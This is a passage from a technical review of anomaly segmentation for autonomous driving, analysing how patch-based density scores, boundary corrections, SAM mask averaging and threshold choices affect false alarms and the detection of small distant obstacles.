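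Training on pure patches therefore doesn't cause widespread false alarms at boundaries, at least with DINO features on familiar streets and fairly conspicuous anomalies. Boundary patches may still score higher than pure ones. On the Lost and Found validation images, where the objects are smaller and the surroundings less familiar, FPR95 is 2.5% for SAFe and 8.9% for PixOOD. Boundaries could account for much of either figure, but Delić and colleagues don't separate them from other false alarms.

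### How distance shrinks an object below one patch

An object of width $w$ at distance $z$ appears $fw/z$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. *Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection* (Lis, Honari and colleagues, 2022) gives the Cityscapes focal length as 2,265 pixels. An obstacle 0.3 metres wide at 50 metres therefore spans 2,265 × 0.3 / 50 = 13.6 pixels, which is less than the 16-pixel width of one feature-map location at stride 16.

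The last two columns of the next table show how much a square obstacle of this width covers of the 16×16 patch it fills most. The amount depends on how the obstacle lines up with the grid.

| Distance | Pixels per metre | Width of a 0.3 m obstacle | Best alignment | Worst alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 227 | 68 pixels | 100% | 100% |
| 20 m | 113 | 34 pixels | 100% | 100% |
| 30 m | 76 | 23 pixels | 100% | 50% |
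| 50 m | 45 | 14 pixels | 72% | 18% |
| 75 m | 30 | 9 pixels | 32% | 8% |
| 100 m | 23 | 7 pixels | 18% | 5% |

Beyond about 21 metres, the obstacle is no longer certain to fill any patch. At 50 metres, a shift of a few pixels can determine whether a detector finds it. Suppose the obstacle's own features lie 20 units from the road mean, so a patch it fills has an average squared distance of 400 + 256 = 656, twice the cut-off. With the best alignment, the blend of obstacle and road averages about 361, which still exceeds the cut-off. With the worst, the obstacle is split over four patches that each average about 193. These patches score as more normal than empty road because blending the features averages out some of the noise.

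Poor alignment with the patch grid also affects larger obstacles. The cardboard box from the first section, 48 pixels wide and 32 high, fills six patches when it lines up with the grid. Moved by 8 pixels in both directions, it completely fills only two, and two thirds of its pixels are in patches it shares with the road. Catching 95% of anomalous pixels then requires flagging some of these mixed patches, which lowers the threshold for the whole test set.

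Distance also affects ordinary scenery. On a flat road seen by a level camera, the number of pixels per metre at any point equals the number of rows between that point and the horizon divided by the camera's height in metres. Lis and colleagues assume a height of 1.5 metres for RoadObstacle21, which puts road at 50 metres 68 rows below the horizon and road at 100 metres 34 rows below it. All the road beyond 50 metres therefore covers about four rows of a stride-16 grid, which also contain the lower parts of every distant car, kerb and pedestrian. A person half a metre wide spans 11 pixels at 100 metres and is too narrow to fill 90% of a patch when more than about 79 metres away, so pure-patch training never includes people beyond that distance. Patches in this part of the image often mix several classes, and they will score as anomalous if those classes are far apart in feature space.

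Angus and colleagues show one Cityscapes scene where most pixels at the end of the road score high. The scores are softmax entropy, as in their boundary pictures. The shaded side of the street also scores high, so distance isn't the only cause of false alarms in this scene.

### Measurements by distance and size

The most detailed measurements come from *DenseHybrid* (2022), which divides Lost and Found into distance ranges using the depth data supplied with the images. The ranges stop at 50 metres because the depth data contain errors. Lost and Found's camera setup matches that of Cityscapes, so the table of obstacle sizes applies. SynBoost, one of the four detectors compared, uses differences between the image and a version regenerated from the predicted labels. All values are percentages.

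| Detector | FPR95, 5–10 m | 15–20 m | 25–30 m | 35–40 m | 45–50 m | AP, 5–10 m | AP, 45–50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 16.4 | 28.8 | 41.3 | 44.7 | 45.3 | 28.7 | 33.7 |
| Max-logit | 5.4 | 5.9 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 76.1 | 73.9 |
| SynBoost | 0.2 | 25.0 | 18.8 | 25.4 | 29.9 | 93.7 | 53.3 |
| DenseHybrid | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 90.7 | 82.1 |

FPR95 is higher at the farthest range than at the nearest for all four detectors, although it doesn't always rise steadily with distance. AP doesn't follow this pattern, and it improves for softmax confidence. AP depends on the share of anomalous pixels, which probably differs between the ranges, so FPR95 is the better measure for comparing them. However, FPR95 would rise whether distant scenery scored higher or distant obstacles scored lower, so we can't tell from it which happened.

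None of the four is a pure feature-density model. DenseHybrid comes closest, because half of its score is an unnormalised density computed from the logits, but it also trains on pasted objects. It reaches an AP of 82.1% at 45 to 50 metres, so obstacles of this size are detectable in principle. A density model that scores one vector per 16×16 patch may still have more trouble with them. Delić and colleagues say the patches limit how well PixOOD locates small anomalies.

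Lis and colleagues found that many false alarms are close to the car. A leaf 10 centimetres wide at 5 metres spans 45 pixels, the same as a 0.3-metre obstacle at 15 metres, so a detector without distance information can't distinguish them by size. They trained their own network on pasted objects sized to suit their distance, and gave it a map of the number of pixels per metre at every point on the road. On RoadObstacle21, these changes removed many false alarms close to the camera and slightly increased the number of obstacles found.

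Together, the two changes raised AP, a pixel measure, only from 73.3% to 75.2%. They raised the average F1 score, which counts whole obstacles and balances missed ones against false detections, from 43.7% to 67.1%. Networks trained on objects of arbitrary size often covered more of a large obstacle but missed small ones entirely. This barely affects pixel measures. A 0.3-metre square obstacle covers about 4,600 pixels at 10 metres and 185 at 50 metres. If a test set consisted of one of each, a detector could miss the distant one and still catch 96% of the anomalous pixels, enough for a perfect FPR95.

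Lis and colleagues also list object-level results for two feature-density models. They report the average overlap between true obstacles and the flagged area, which helps to reveal missed obstacles, and the average precision of the flagged regions, which helps to reveal false alarms. For the 2019 flows, overlap is 37.8% on Lost and Found and 35.6% on RoadObstacle21, but precision falls from 35.2% to 2.9%, so the main problem on RoadObstacle21 is false alarms. Its more varied road surfaces are a likelier cause than distance. Chan and colleagues note that obstacle distances also vary more in RoadObstacle21, but if small, distant obstacles were the main difficulty, overlap should have dropped too. For the Mahalanobis distance, overlap falls sharply, from 33.8% to 13.5%, while precision drops from 31.7% to 21.8%. Small obstacles may be part of the reason, but no results by obstacle distance have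 been published for either model.

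## Reducing false alarms from blended features

To reduce false alarms from mixed patches, one can make the patches smaller, train the density model to account for mixed ones, or correct the score map afterwards. All three approaches can hide real obstacles, because a false alarm along a kerb and a distant box both appear as narrow areas of high scores.

### Changes before scoring

The easiest change is to put mixed patches back into the training data. At stride 16, an image with 6,000 pixels of class boundary has about 375 mixed patches, so the Cityscapes training set should contain about 1.1 million. Labelling each one with the class that covers the largest part of it would widen the class Gaussians, which would lower the anomaly scores of unknown objects as well as those of mixed patches.

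A separate Gaussian for each pair of neighbouring classes might work better. In the two-class model from the last section, patches that are half road and half sidewalk form their own cluster midway between the class means. Under a Gaussian fitted to this cluster, the blends have an average squared distance of 256, the same as pure vectors, however far apart the classes are, and the road Gaussian stays narrow. Nineteen classes make 171 pairs, which would need about 5.7 million parameters in 256 dimensions. Patches with other proportions would need further Gaussians, and some pairs of classes rarely meet.

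A patch half filled by an unknown box is not a mixture of two known classes, so it could still get a high anomaly score. But the design would miss an object whose features lie between those of road and sidewalk. Nobody seems to have tested the design on road scenes. The closest test, Vojíř and colleagues' comparison of purity thresholds, covered only the road area.

A finer feature map makes each patch smaller. Going from stride 16 to stride 8 halves the area of the patches along 6,000 pixels of boundary, from 96,000 pixels to 48,000. It also doubles the distance up to which a 0.3-metre obstacle is certain to fill a patch, from about 21 metres to about 42. But finer maps usually come from earlier layers, whose features may separate objects less well. Delić and colleagues used two ConvNeXt stages, and the finer one alone had an FPR95 of 10.2%, compared with 7.8% for the coarser one.

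Enlarging the input image avoids this problem because the features still come from the last layer. Doubling the height and width of a Cityscapes image gives 32,768 patches instead of 8,192, each covering 8 by 8 of the original pixels. The enlarged image contains no new detail, but a small obstacle fills more patches. A vision transformer compares every patch with every other, so the number of comparisons grows sixteenfold. The density model also needs training features from images enlarged by the same factor, since a car at twice its usual size may produce different features.

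The available tests of image size come from industrial inspection, where the anomalies are scratches and dents. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) compares eight detectors at image widths of 128, 256 and 512 pixels. The best F1 score over pixels was higher at 512 than at 128 for seven of them, in one case 57.3% against 30.3%, but fell from 42.6% to 34.9% for the eighth. AUROC for finding defective images was lower at 512 pixels than at 256 for three detectors, with the largest drop from 90.7% to 82.5%.

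*RADIOlogy* (2026), which tests a detector that needs no training, reports the best segmentation at 448 pixels. Larger images kept helping on datasets with fine detail but clearly hurt on textures. The paper suggests that each patch then covers too little of the scene to carry enough information, which could also be true of a patch of asphalt. But the paper's images are much smaller than a Cityscapes frame, so the best size for road scenes could be quite different.

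Enlarging only the part of the image where objects are small may be enough. A strip 128 pixels high around the horizon, enlarged to twice its size, adds 4,096 patches, half as many as the full image has. This too would need testing, particularly on hills, where the horizon moves.

### Erosion and dilation

*Erosion* replaces each score with the lowest score in a window around it, and *dilation* replaces it with the highest. Erosion followed by dilation removes high-scoring areas too narrow to contain the window, and largely restores wider ones. With a window of three pixels, the row 2, 2, 9, 2, 2 becomes 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, while 2, 9, 9, 9, 2 stays unchanged.

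Angus and colleagues used a series of erosion, dilation and other filters to remove class boundaries from their score maps. This generally improved performance, but only by about 0.001 on measures that run from 0 to 1. Their results may understate the benefit, because the test on Indian roads left out the boundaries between road, sidewalk and buildings.

The harm to small obstacles is easier to predict. A window 21 pixels wide would remove the 17-pixel strip from the last section's interpolation example. It would also remove a 0.3-metre obstacle at 50 metres, which is 14 pixels wide, but keep the same obstacle at 30 metres, where it is 23 pixels wide. Rai and colleagues compared obstacle sizes across several road datasets and found that very small obstacles are frequent in all of them.

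### Replacing scores at predicted boundaries

A more selective filter changes only the scores near a boundary between predicted classes. Jung and colleagues designed one for logits. They first standardize the largest logit $L$ at each pixel by the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ that are usual for its predicted class $\hat y$,

$$S = \frac{L - \mu_{\hat y}}{\sigma_{\hat y}},$$

so that a score of −2 has the same meaning for road as for pole. Here low values are anomalous, and the final anomaly score is $-S$.

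The correction then runs for several rounds. In round $i$, a mask marks the pixels close to a change of predicted class:

$$M^{(i)}_{h,w} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat y_{h',w'} \ne \hat y_{h,w} \text{ for some } |h-h'| + |w-w'| \le r_i, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Pixels with $M = 0$ form the boundary band. Each takes the average score of the pixels outside the band in the 3 × 3 window $R$ around it:

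$$S^{(i+1)}_{h,w} = \frac{\sum_{R} S^{(i)} M^{(i)}}{\sum_{R} M^{(i)}}.$$

If a band pixel scores −3 and the three pixels in its window that lie outside the band score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, its new score is 0.3. Where the whole window lies inside the band, the formula divides zero by zero, so the code presumably leaves the score unchanged. The band narrows each round, and the scores from outside it move one pixel closer to the boundary. Jung and colleagues start with a width of 8, reduce it by 2 each round, and run four rounds.

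A width of 8 probably means a band of 4 pixels on each side of a boundary, although the formula gives 8 on each side. *Supplementary for Standardized Max Logits* (2021) explains that each round takes one pixel off each side, which implies the narrower band. If $r_i$ were 8, 6, 4 and 2 on each side, the 3 × 3 windows could not carry the scores from outside the band all the way in, and the pixels right beside the boundary would never change.

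After the last round, a Gaussian filter smooths the whole map. It takes 7 × 7 samples spaced 6 pixels apart, so it spans 37 pixels in width. The supplement reports results for different numbers of rounds and spacings on the Lost and Found validation images of Fishyscapes. All results are percentages and include every step of the method.

| Setting | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round, spacing 6 | 36.26 | 15.48 |
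| 2 rounds, spacing 6 | 36.44 | 15.19 |
| 4 rounds, spacing 6 | 36.55 | 14.53 |
| 5 rounds, spacing 6 | 36.44 | 14.22 |
| 4 rounds, spacing 1 | 33.25 | 14.50 |
| 4 rounds, spacing 3 | 35.57 | 14.33 |
| 4 rounds, spacing 10 | 35.64 | 15.31 |

Going from one round to four lowers FPR95 by about one point and barely changes AP. Smoothing over a wider area raises AP by 3.3 points. Jung and colleagues chose the settings on the same 100 images, so these modest gains may be slightly overstated.

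Most of the method's improvement comes from standardization. In *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, Yan and Elger (2026) list an AP of only 18.8% and an FPR95 of 38.1% for the plain max-logit on these images. On 30 validation images from RoadObstacle21, they list an AP of 18.6% and an FPR95 of 91.3% for the full method, far worse than the 43.4% and 3.8% for softmax confidence. These results don't separate the effect of the boundary correction from that of standardization, which could itself fail on unfamiliar road surfaces.

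### What the boundary correction does to a small obstacle

If the segmenter outlines an obstacle exactly but gives it the wrong class, such as car, the printed formula places the whole obstacle inside the first band when it is up to 16 pixels wide. With 4 pixels per side, the limit is 8 pixels.

In the first round, the band covers all of an obstacle 8 pixels wide, as well as the road next to it. The 3 × 3 windows inside the obstacle therefore contain no usable road pixels, so the road's scores don't replace the obstacle's. In the second round, the band is 3 pixels wide on each side, which leaves the obstacle's two central columns outside it with their original scores. These scores spread outwards over the remaining rounds, so the obstacle still scores as anomalous at the end if its centre did at the start, but not if only its edges did.

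An obstacle is more likely to lose its high score when the predicted outline is wrong. Suppose the obstacle is 10 pixels wide, and the segmenter labels the central 4 columns as car and the outer 3 on each side as road. On a line through the middle, those outer pixels lie inside the band on the road side, so they get roughly the score of the real road beyond them, and only 4 of the 10 pixels keep a high score. If the predicted outline is too large, road pixels get high scores instead. For example, if an 8-pixel obstacle is in the middle of a 16-pixel area labelled as car, the 4 road pixels on each side take on the obstacle's high score.

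When the segmenter labels the whole obstacle as road, it predicts no boundary there, so there is no band and the correction has no effect.

The smoothing step threatens small obstacles more directly. If the Gaussian's standard deviation equals the spacing between samples, the central sample has 16% of the weight. A 6×6-pixel obstacle contains only one sample at a time, so it keeps 16% of its contrast with the road. A 14×14-pixel obstacle keeps 78% at its centre and 48% at its corners. Sanghun Jung, the method's first author, acknowledges in an online summary, *Standardized Max Logits [Eng]*, that smoothing can remove small obstacles along with the false alarms.

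These steps would need changes to work on a density map. Jung and colleagues found that the correction mostly worsened results for unstandardized scores. The obvious way to standardize a density map is to subtract the predicted class's usual negative log-density from each pixel's value, then divide by that class's usual spread.

The band is also too narrow for a stride-16 grid. In the earlier interpolation example, a blended location scores 400, its neighbours score 256, and the threshold is 324. If the boundary runs through the middle of the blended patch, the first pixel outside a 4-pixel band still scores about 360, so the correction would replace one blended score with another and leave the pixels above the threshold. The band would have to extend about 16 pixels on each side to reach the neighbouring locations, and it would then completely cover obstacles up to 32 pixels wide.

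### Evening out scores within an object mask

A detector can look for the outline of each object and make the scores inside it agree, instead of working at a fixed distance from a boundary. The Segment Anything models, SAM 2 and SAM 3, outline regions of an image without needing to know their class. FlowCLAS and SAFe use such outlines, called *masks*, after computing their score maps.

FlowCLAS processes each SAM 2 mask as follows:

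1. Sort the anomaly scores inside the mask into a histogram with 20 bins.
2. Find the bin that contains the most pixels, and compute the average score in it.
3. Give this average to every pixel of the mask whose score falls outside the bin. The other pixels keep their scores.

Suppose a mask has ten pixels with scores of 0.81, 0.82, 0.82, 0.83, 0.83, 0.84, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.95, and the bins are 0.05 wide. The first six fall into the bin from 0.80 to 0.85 and average 0.825, so the other four change to 0.825. A plain average over the mask would be lower, at 0.71, because it includes the low scores.

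Using the most common bin as the score can also be misleading. Suppose 30% of an obstacle's pixels score about 0.2, and the other 70% are spread evenly over ten bins between 0.5 and 1. Each of these ten bins holds only 7% of the pixels, so the bin at 0.2 is the most common and the whole obstacle is scored at about 0.2. The plain average would be about 0.59.

Lee and colleagues tested this step on FlowCLAS and two other detectors, RbA and UNO. Both build on Mask2Former, a segmenter that predicts whole masks, and train with outlier exposure. Each cell gives the result in percent, first without the step and then with it.

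| Detector | Lost and Found AP | FPR95 | Road Anomaly AP | FPR95 | ALLO AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 70.8 → 73.7 | 6.3 → 7.5 | 85.4 → 85.8 | 6.9 → 6.7 | 50.5 → 47.2 | 75.5 → 77.0 |
| UNO | 81.8 → 82.6 | 1.3 → 1.3 | 88.8 → 87.8 | 6.4 → 10.6 | 80.8 → 81.1 | 5.4 → 9.1 |
| FlowCLAS | 86.1 → 88.8 | 0.6 → 0.7 | 92.0 → 93.0 | 4.0 → 3.3 | 86.7 → 88.4 | 11.6 → 6.6 |

FlowCLAS's FPR95 on Lost and Found rises slightly, although Lee and colleagues describe its gains as consistent across all measures. RbA gets worse on both measures on ALLO's space-station images, as does UNO on Road Anomaly. Lee and colleagues suspect that the masks from SAM 2 don't match those from Mask2Former, so the averages cover the wrong areas. Another likely reason is that RbA and UNO already score whole masks, so they have less inconsistency to correct.

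SAFe uses the plain average. It prompts SAM 3 with a regular grid of points and gets a set of masks $M_n$, each of which gives every pixel a probability of belonging to the mask. The score $s_n$ of a mask is the average anomaly score over the pixels where this probability exceeds 0.5. The new score map is a weighted average of the mask scores:

$$S_{\text{seg}} = \frac{\sum_n s_n M_n}{\sum_n M_n}.$$

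For example, a crate with a mask score of 8 might sit on a road with a mask score of 1. A pixel well inside the crate might have a probability of 0.9 for the crate mask and 0.1 for the road mask, so its new score is (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1) / 1.0 = 7.3. A pixel at the crate's edge, with a probability of 0.5 for each mask, has a new score of 4.5.

Averaging works well against blended features along the edges of large regions. Suppose 50,000 of the 700,000 road pixels in an image score 400 because they lie near a kerb, and the rest score 256. The average is 266, well below the threshold of 324, so the false alarm disappears.

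On small familiar objects, averaging can instead enlarge the false alarm. With the same scores, a mask's average exceeds the threshold of 324 once more than 47% of its pixels are blended. In a square 48 pixels wide, 56% of the pixels lie near the outline. If they all score 400, the average is 337 and the detector flags the entire object, including the 44% of pixels that scored as normal before averaging. A square 160 pixels wide averages only 283, so the detector does not flag it.

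Detecting a small unknown obstacle depends on SAM giving it its own mask. Suppose an obstacle of 185 pixels scores 0.9, but SAM includes it in a road mask of 10,000 pixels whose other scores are 0.1. Averaging gives the whole mask a score of 0.115, which makes the obstacle indistinguishable from the road. FlowCLAS's step also hides the obstacle, because the most common bin contains road scores.

The point grid can also miss small obstacles. With 32 points in each direction on a Cityscapes image, the points would be 32 pixels apart vertically and 64 horizontally, so an obstacle 14 pixels wide and high would have about a 10% chance of containing one. SAM may still outline the obstacle from a nearby point, but if no mask fits it, the formula cannot keep the original score. The formula divides by the sum of the probabilities, so even very small probabilities from the surrounding masks determine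 the result.

### Suppressing familiar surfaces by name

SAM 3 also accepts text prompts. After averaging, SAFe prompts it with "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and merges the five resulting masks. Every pixel in the merged mask gets the lowest score in the image, and all other pixels keep their scores. If the averaged scores run from −3 to 12, a patch of wet road with a score of 9 drops to −3. Delić and colleagues show an example where this removes a false alarm caused by a drawing on the road.

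They chose these classes because they cover large, continuous areas that SAM 3 can find reliably. As a result, the step doesn't reduce false alarms on distant cars, pedestrians or poles. It also has to be adapted for any setting other than a road.

The next table shows the effect of averaging, alone and followed by suppression, for SAFe, UNO and PixOOD. All figures are percentages on the validation images.

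| Detector and step | Road Anomaly AP | FPR95 | Static AP | FPR95 | Lost and Found AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 88.5 | 7.4 | 98.0 | 0.04 | 81.8 | 1.3 |
| UNO, averaging | 88.1 | 9.1 | 99.4 | 0.01 | 88.7 | 2.7 |
| UNO, both | 88.6 | 7.6 | 99.4 | 0.01 | 89.1 | 1.1 |
| PixOOD | 66.4 | 27.9 | 96.6 | 0.2 | 40.6 | 8.9 |
| PixOOD, averaging | 72.3 | 25.1 | 94.1 | 1.3 | 66.5 | 13.0 |
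| PixOOD, both | 77.8 | 14.9 | 95.9 | 0.5 | 73.1 | 5.2 |
| SAFe | 89.7 | 7.6 | 97.5 | 0.2 | 60.4 | 2.5 |
| SAFe, averaging | 92.7 | 7.7 | 99.6 | 0.004 | 77.2 | 6.7 |
| SAFe, both | 93.7 | 5.8 | 99.6 | 0.004 | 81.3 | 11.0 |

AP on Lost and Found rises far more than with any filter, by 32.5 points for PixOOD and 20.9 for SAFe. But averaging alone raises FPR95 there for all three detectors, and PixOOD does worse on Static even after suppression. Delić and colleagues explain that averaging can spread high scores from a few noisy locations over a whole familiar region. Suppression mostly corrects this, except for SAFe on Lost and Found, where it raises FPR95 further.

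### How AP and FPR95 can both rise

The hardest few objects determine FPR95 but have little effect on AP, so a mask step can improve AP and still make FPR95 worse. Take a test set with 100 anomalous pixels and 10,000 normal ones:

| | Without masks | With masks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pixels scoring at least as high as the easiest 80 anomalous ones | 80 | 5 |
| Normal pixels scoring at least as high as all 100 anomalous ones | 250 | 1,100 |
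| Precision at 80% recall | 50% | 94% |
| Precision at 100% recall | 29% | 8% |
| AP | 46% | 77% |
| FPR95 | 2.5% | 11.0% |

In this example, the anomalous pixels form two groups, and all pixels within a group have the same score. The masks give the 80 easy pixels high scores, so few normal pixels rank above them. The other 20 belong to an object that SAM has merged with the road, which lowers their scores. AP is still 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.77, because the low precision applies to only a fifth of the anomalous pixels. But catching 95% of the anomalous pixels requires catching some of that fifth, which also flags 1,100 normal pixels.

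Suppression can raise FPR95 even when it affects few anomalous pixels. The measure allows a detector to miss 5% of them. If suppression sends 3% to the bottom of the ranking, the detector has to catch 95 of every 97 that remain, or about 98%. The threshold then has to fall far enough to include objects that the detector could previously miss.

The other detectors' results support this explanation over a large loss of obstacles. The text prompts use only the image, so the suppressed area should be the same for all three detectors, and UNO still reaches an FPR95 of 1.1% with that area suppressed. That would be very unlikely if the area contained much more than 5% of the anomalous pixels. Apparently, UNO scores the remaining obstacles high enough to keep its FPR95 low despite a small loss, and SAFe doesn't.

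Delić and colleagues consider the higher FPR95 acceptable given the gain in AP, but that depends on the use. In a full Cityscapes-sized frame, an FPR95 of 2.5% corresponds to up to about 52,000 falsely flagged pixels, and 11.0% to up to about 231,000. For a vehicle that must detect nearly every obstacle, SAFe's unprocessed score is the better choice on this dataset.

### When the mask model takes an obstacle for road

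If SAM 3 includes a flat piece of cardboard in its road mask, suppression gives the cardboard the lowest score in the image, even if it was extremely improbable under the density model. No threshold can sensibly correct this, because one low enough to flag the cardboard would flag every pixel in the image. The same could happen to a deep pothole, or to a bale of hay that SAM 3 misclassifies as vegetation. The density model's main advantage is that it can flag an object without recognising it, but suppression lets SAM 3's mask override its score, even though SAM 3 may have misrecognised the object.

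Related systems have made similar errors. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an attempt to separate normal regions from anomalous ones directly with Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects described in text. Results got worse, partly because the detector's missed and false detections carried over into the anomaly map. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) tried removing the ground from laser scans before looking for anomalies. This worked at short range, but it often mistook objects for ground at longer distances and on uneven roads.

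However, SAFe's very low FPR95 on RoadObstacle21 was measured with both steps applied, so suppression must leave the great majority of obstacle pixels there alone. It could still remove small obstacles, because they contribute so few pixels. Delić and colleagues also report results on OoDIS, a benchmark that scores whole objects. When objects count as found if their overlap with the predicted mask is at least 50%, SAFe's AP is 66.7% on RoadObstacle21 and 51.6% on Lost and Found. These results are better than those of earlier methods but far below the pixel scores. Some of the gap comes from objects that the masks split or merge, so the gap doesn't measure how many obstacles suppression removes.

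Yan and Elger use the road mask more safely, by treating holes in it as evidence of an obstacle. They take the road mask from Mask2Former, fill in its outline, and mark the areas inside the outline that the mask leaves out. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then compares each marked region with descriptions of the 19 known classes. If CLIP's confidence in any class exceeds 0.8, the region gets a score of 0.05. Otherwise it gets 0.99.

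Compared with Maskomaly, the method it builds on, this step raises AP on Lost and Found from 17.2% to 67.4% and lowers FPR95 from 35.7% to 11.2%. On the RoadObstacle21 validation images, AP rises from 88.5% to 93.2%. On the RoadAnomaly21 validation images, where obstacles are often large or off the road, AP falls from 94.1% to 92.8%. An obstacle that Mask2Former labels as road leaves no hole, so this step misses it, but the obstacle keeps its original score. CLIP can still wrongly reject an obstacle that does leave a hole, and a region only a few pixels wide gives it little information.

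SAFe sets every pixel in the named areas to the minimum score. It could instead do this only where the original density score is moderately high, and keep scores far beyond anything on normal validation images. A kerb or a wet patch would then usually still be suppressed, while a strongly anomalous object on the road would keep its score. The cutoff would have to be applied to the scores before averaging, since averaging over a large road mask may already have diluted a small obstacle's score. Delić and colleagues don't test such a rule, and it would bring back some of the false alarms that suppression now removes.

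## Setting a threshold and testing the detector

AP and FPR95 depend only on how the scores rank the pixels. A detector in a car also needs a threshold, which developers have to set before the car encounters an obstacle.

### Choosing the threshold

The simplest method needs only normal images that were not used to fit the density model. It runs the detector on them and sets the threshold at a high percentile of their scores, such as the 99.9th. About 2,100 normal pixels in a Cityscapes-sized frame then score above the threshold, which is the area of eight locations at stride 16. The held-out images should show different streets from the training images. Density models tend to give their training vectors, and near-copies of them, lower anomaly scores than new ones, so a threshold set on familiar streets would cause more false alarms than planned. This method controls the false-alarm rate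 as long as future roads look like the held-out ones, but it doesn't measure how many obstacles the detector will catch.

Using one percentile for all pixels can also hide very uneven errors across classes. If poles cover 1% of the pixels, a threshold at the 99th percentile could flag every pole and nothing else. Setting a separate percentile for each predicted class prevents this, but then the threshold for an unknown object depends on which class the segmenter assigns to it. If the threshold is 312 for road and 500 for pole, a box with a score of 400 counts as an anomaly when it is labeled road but not when it is labeled pole. Rare classes also provide little data for setting a threshold. The 500 validation images of Cityscapes give about 4.1 million feature vectors at stride 16. A class with 0.1% of them has about 4,100, and the top 1% of those is 41 vectors, which might all come from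 one unusual object.

With labelled anomalies, one can choose the threshold that best balances precision $P$ and recall $R$, usually by maximizing the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$. Chan and colleagues do this by default in SegmentMeIfYouCan, using the labels of the test images themselves, so their object-level results depend on a threshold chosen with labels a car would not have. Delić and colleagues instead use validation images to choose SAFe's threshold for separating objects.

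Either way, the choice assumes that future anomalies will be as common as the labelled ones. Suppose a low threshold catches 95% of anomalous pixels and flags 2% of normal ones, while a high threshold catches 60% and flags 0.1%. If 14% of the pixels are anomalous, F1 is 92% for the low threshold and 75% for the high one. If 0.3% are anomalous, it is 22% for the low threshold and 62% for the high one. Maximising F1 would then select the high threshold, which is a poor choice for a car because it misses 40% of the anomalous pixels.

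The exact threshold matters less for some scores. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) uses SAM 2 to segment the road and takes one minus its road confidence as the anomaly score. Nearly all of these scores are close to 0 or 1, so the paper fixes the threshold at 0.5. Density scores usually have no such gap between low and high values, because blended features can fall anywhere between ordinary road and a clear anomaly.

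### Why a density is not a probability of being anomalous

The probability that a feature vector is anomalous depends not only on how common it is among normal vectors, but also on how common it is among anomalies, and on how common anomalies are. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{anomaly} \mid \mathbf{z}) = \frac{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(\mathbf{z})}{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(\mathbf{z}) + (1-\pi)\, p_{\text{in}}(\mathbf{z})},$$

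where $\pi$ is the share of anomalous pixels, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the densities of normal and anomalous vectors. A model fitted to normal images provides only $p_{\text{in}}$.

Suppose $\pi$ is 0.3% and a vector has a log-density of −400 under $p_{\text{in}}$. If its log-density under $p_{\text{out}}$ is −390, the probability that it is anomalous is 98.5%. If its log-density under $p_{\text{out}}$ is −410, the probability is about one in seven million, even though the density score is the same.

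Rescaling a density to a convenient range doesn't make it a probability either. Under a standard Gaussian, FlowCLAS's score is about 0.76 for a typical normal vector and 0.60 even for a vector exactly at the mean, so a score of 0.76 doesn't mean a 76% chance of an anomaly. If the learned standard deviations are below about 0.4, the score at the mean is negative. The scores can still be used for ranking.

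A percentile is easier to interpret, but it ranks a score against those of normal pixels rather than giving the probability that the pixel is anomalous. A score at the 99th percentile means that 1% of normal pixels score at least as high. If 0.3% of all pixels are anomalous and 95% of those score above this threshold, only 22% of the flagged pixels are anomalous.

### What rare anomalies do to precision

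The same calculation makes published false-alarm rates easier to judge. If a share $\pi$ of the pixels is anomalous and the detector catches 95% of them, its precision is

$$\frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR95}}.$$

In Fishyscapes Lost and Found, 0.3% of pixels are anomalous, so a million pixels contain 3,000 anomalous ones, of which the detector detects 2,850. The last column of the table assumes that only one frame in a hundred contains an obstacle.

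| FPR95 | False alarms per million pixels | Precision, 0.3% anomalous | Precision, 0.003% anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,850 | 5% | 0.06% |
| 2.5% | 24,925 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.7% | 6,979 | 29% | 0.4% |
| 0.04% | 399 | 88% | 7% |

On the Lost and Found validation images, SAFe without masks has an FPR95 of 2.5% and FlowCLAS with masks has 0.7%. Even at these low rates, most of the flagged pixels would be false alarms. At a rate of 5%, a two-megapixel frame would have about 100,000 falsely flagged pixels, the area of a square more than 300 pixels wide.

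The last column is closer to actual driving. Blum and colleagues removed Lost and Found images without objects, and every image in RoadAnomaly21 contains at least one anomaly. Most frames on a real drive contain no anomalies, so the share of alarms that are correct will be far lower than the benchmark precision.

### A test for the faults of density scores

AP and FPR95 don't show where the false alarms are. As estimated earlier, patches along class boundaries might cover 96,000 pixels of a Cityscapes frame. A detector that flags 2.5% of normal pixels might flag that share everywhere, or it might flag 40% of the boundary pixels and 0.7% of the rest. Both cases produce about 52,000 falsely flagged pixels, but they need different remedies.

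A more informative test fixes one threshold for the whole test set and breaks the errors down as follows.

| Group by | Measure | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest class boundary: under 8, 8–16, 16–32 or over 32 pixels | Share of normal pixels flagged | Blended features |
| Depth, in steps of 10 metres | Share of normal pixels flagged, and share of obstacles found | Noisy distant scenery or missed distant obstacles |
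| Object size in pixels | Share of objects found | Objects smaller than a patch |
| Road surface, light and weather | Both shares | A threshold that doesn't carry over |

With one fixed threshold, higher scores on distant scenery raise the false positive rate, and lower scores on distant obstacles reduce the true positive rate. Computing a separate FPR95 for each depth range combines both effects in one number. The first two groupings should also be combined, because nearly all distant pixels are close to a boundary.

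Counting whole objects requires a rule for when an object counts as found. In SegmentMeIfYouCan, a connected region of anomalous pixels is a component. For a true component $k$, let $\hat K(k)$ be all the predicted components that touch it, and $A(k)$ the pixels of other true components. The adjusted overlap is

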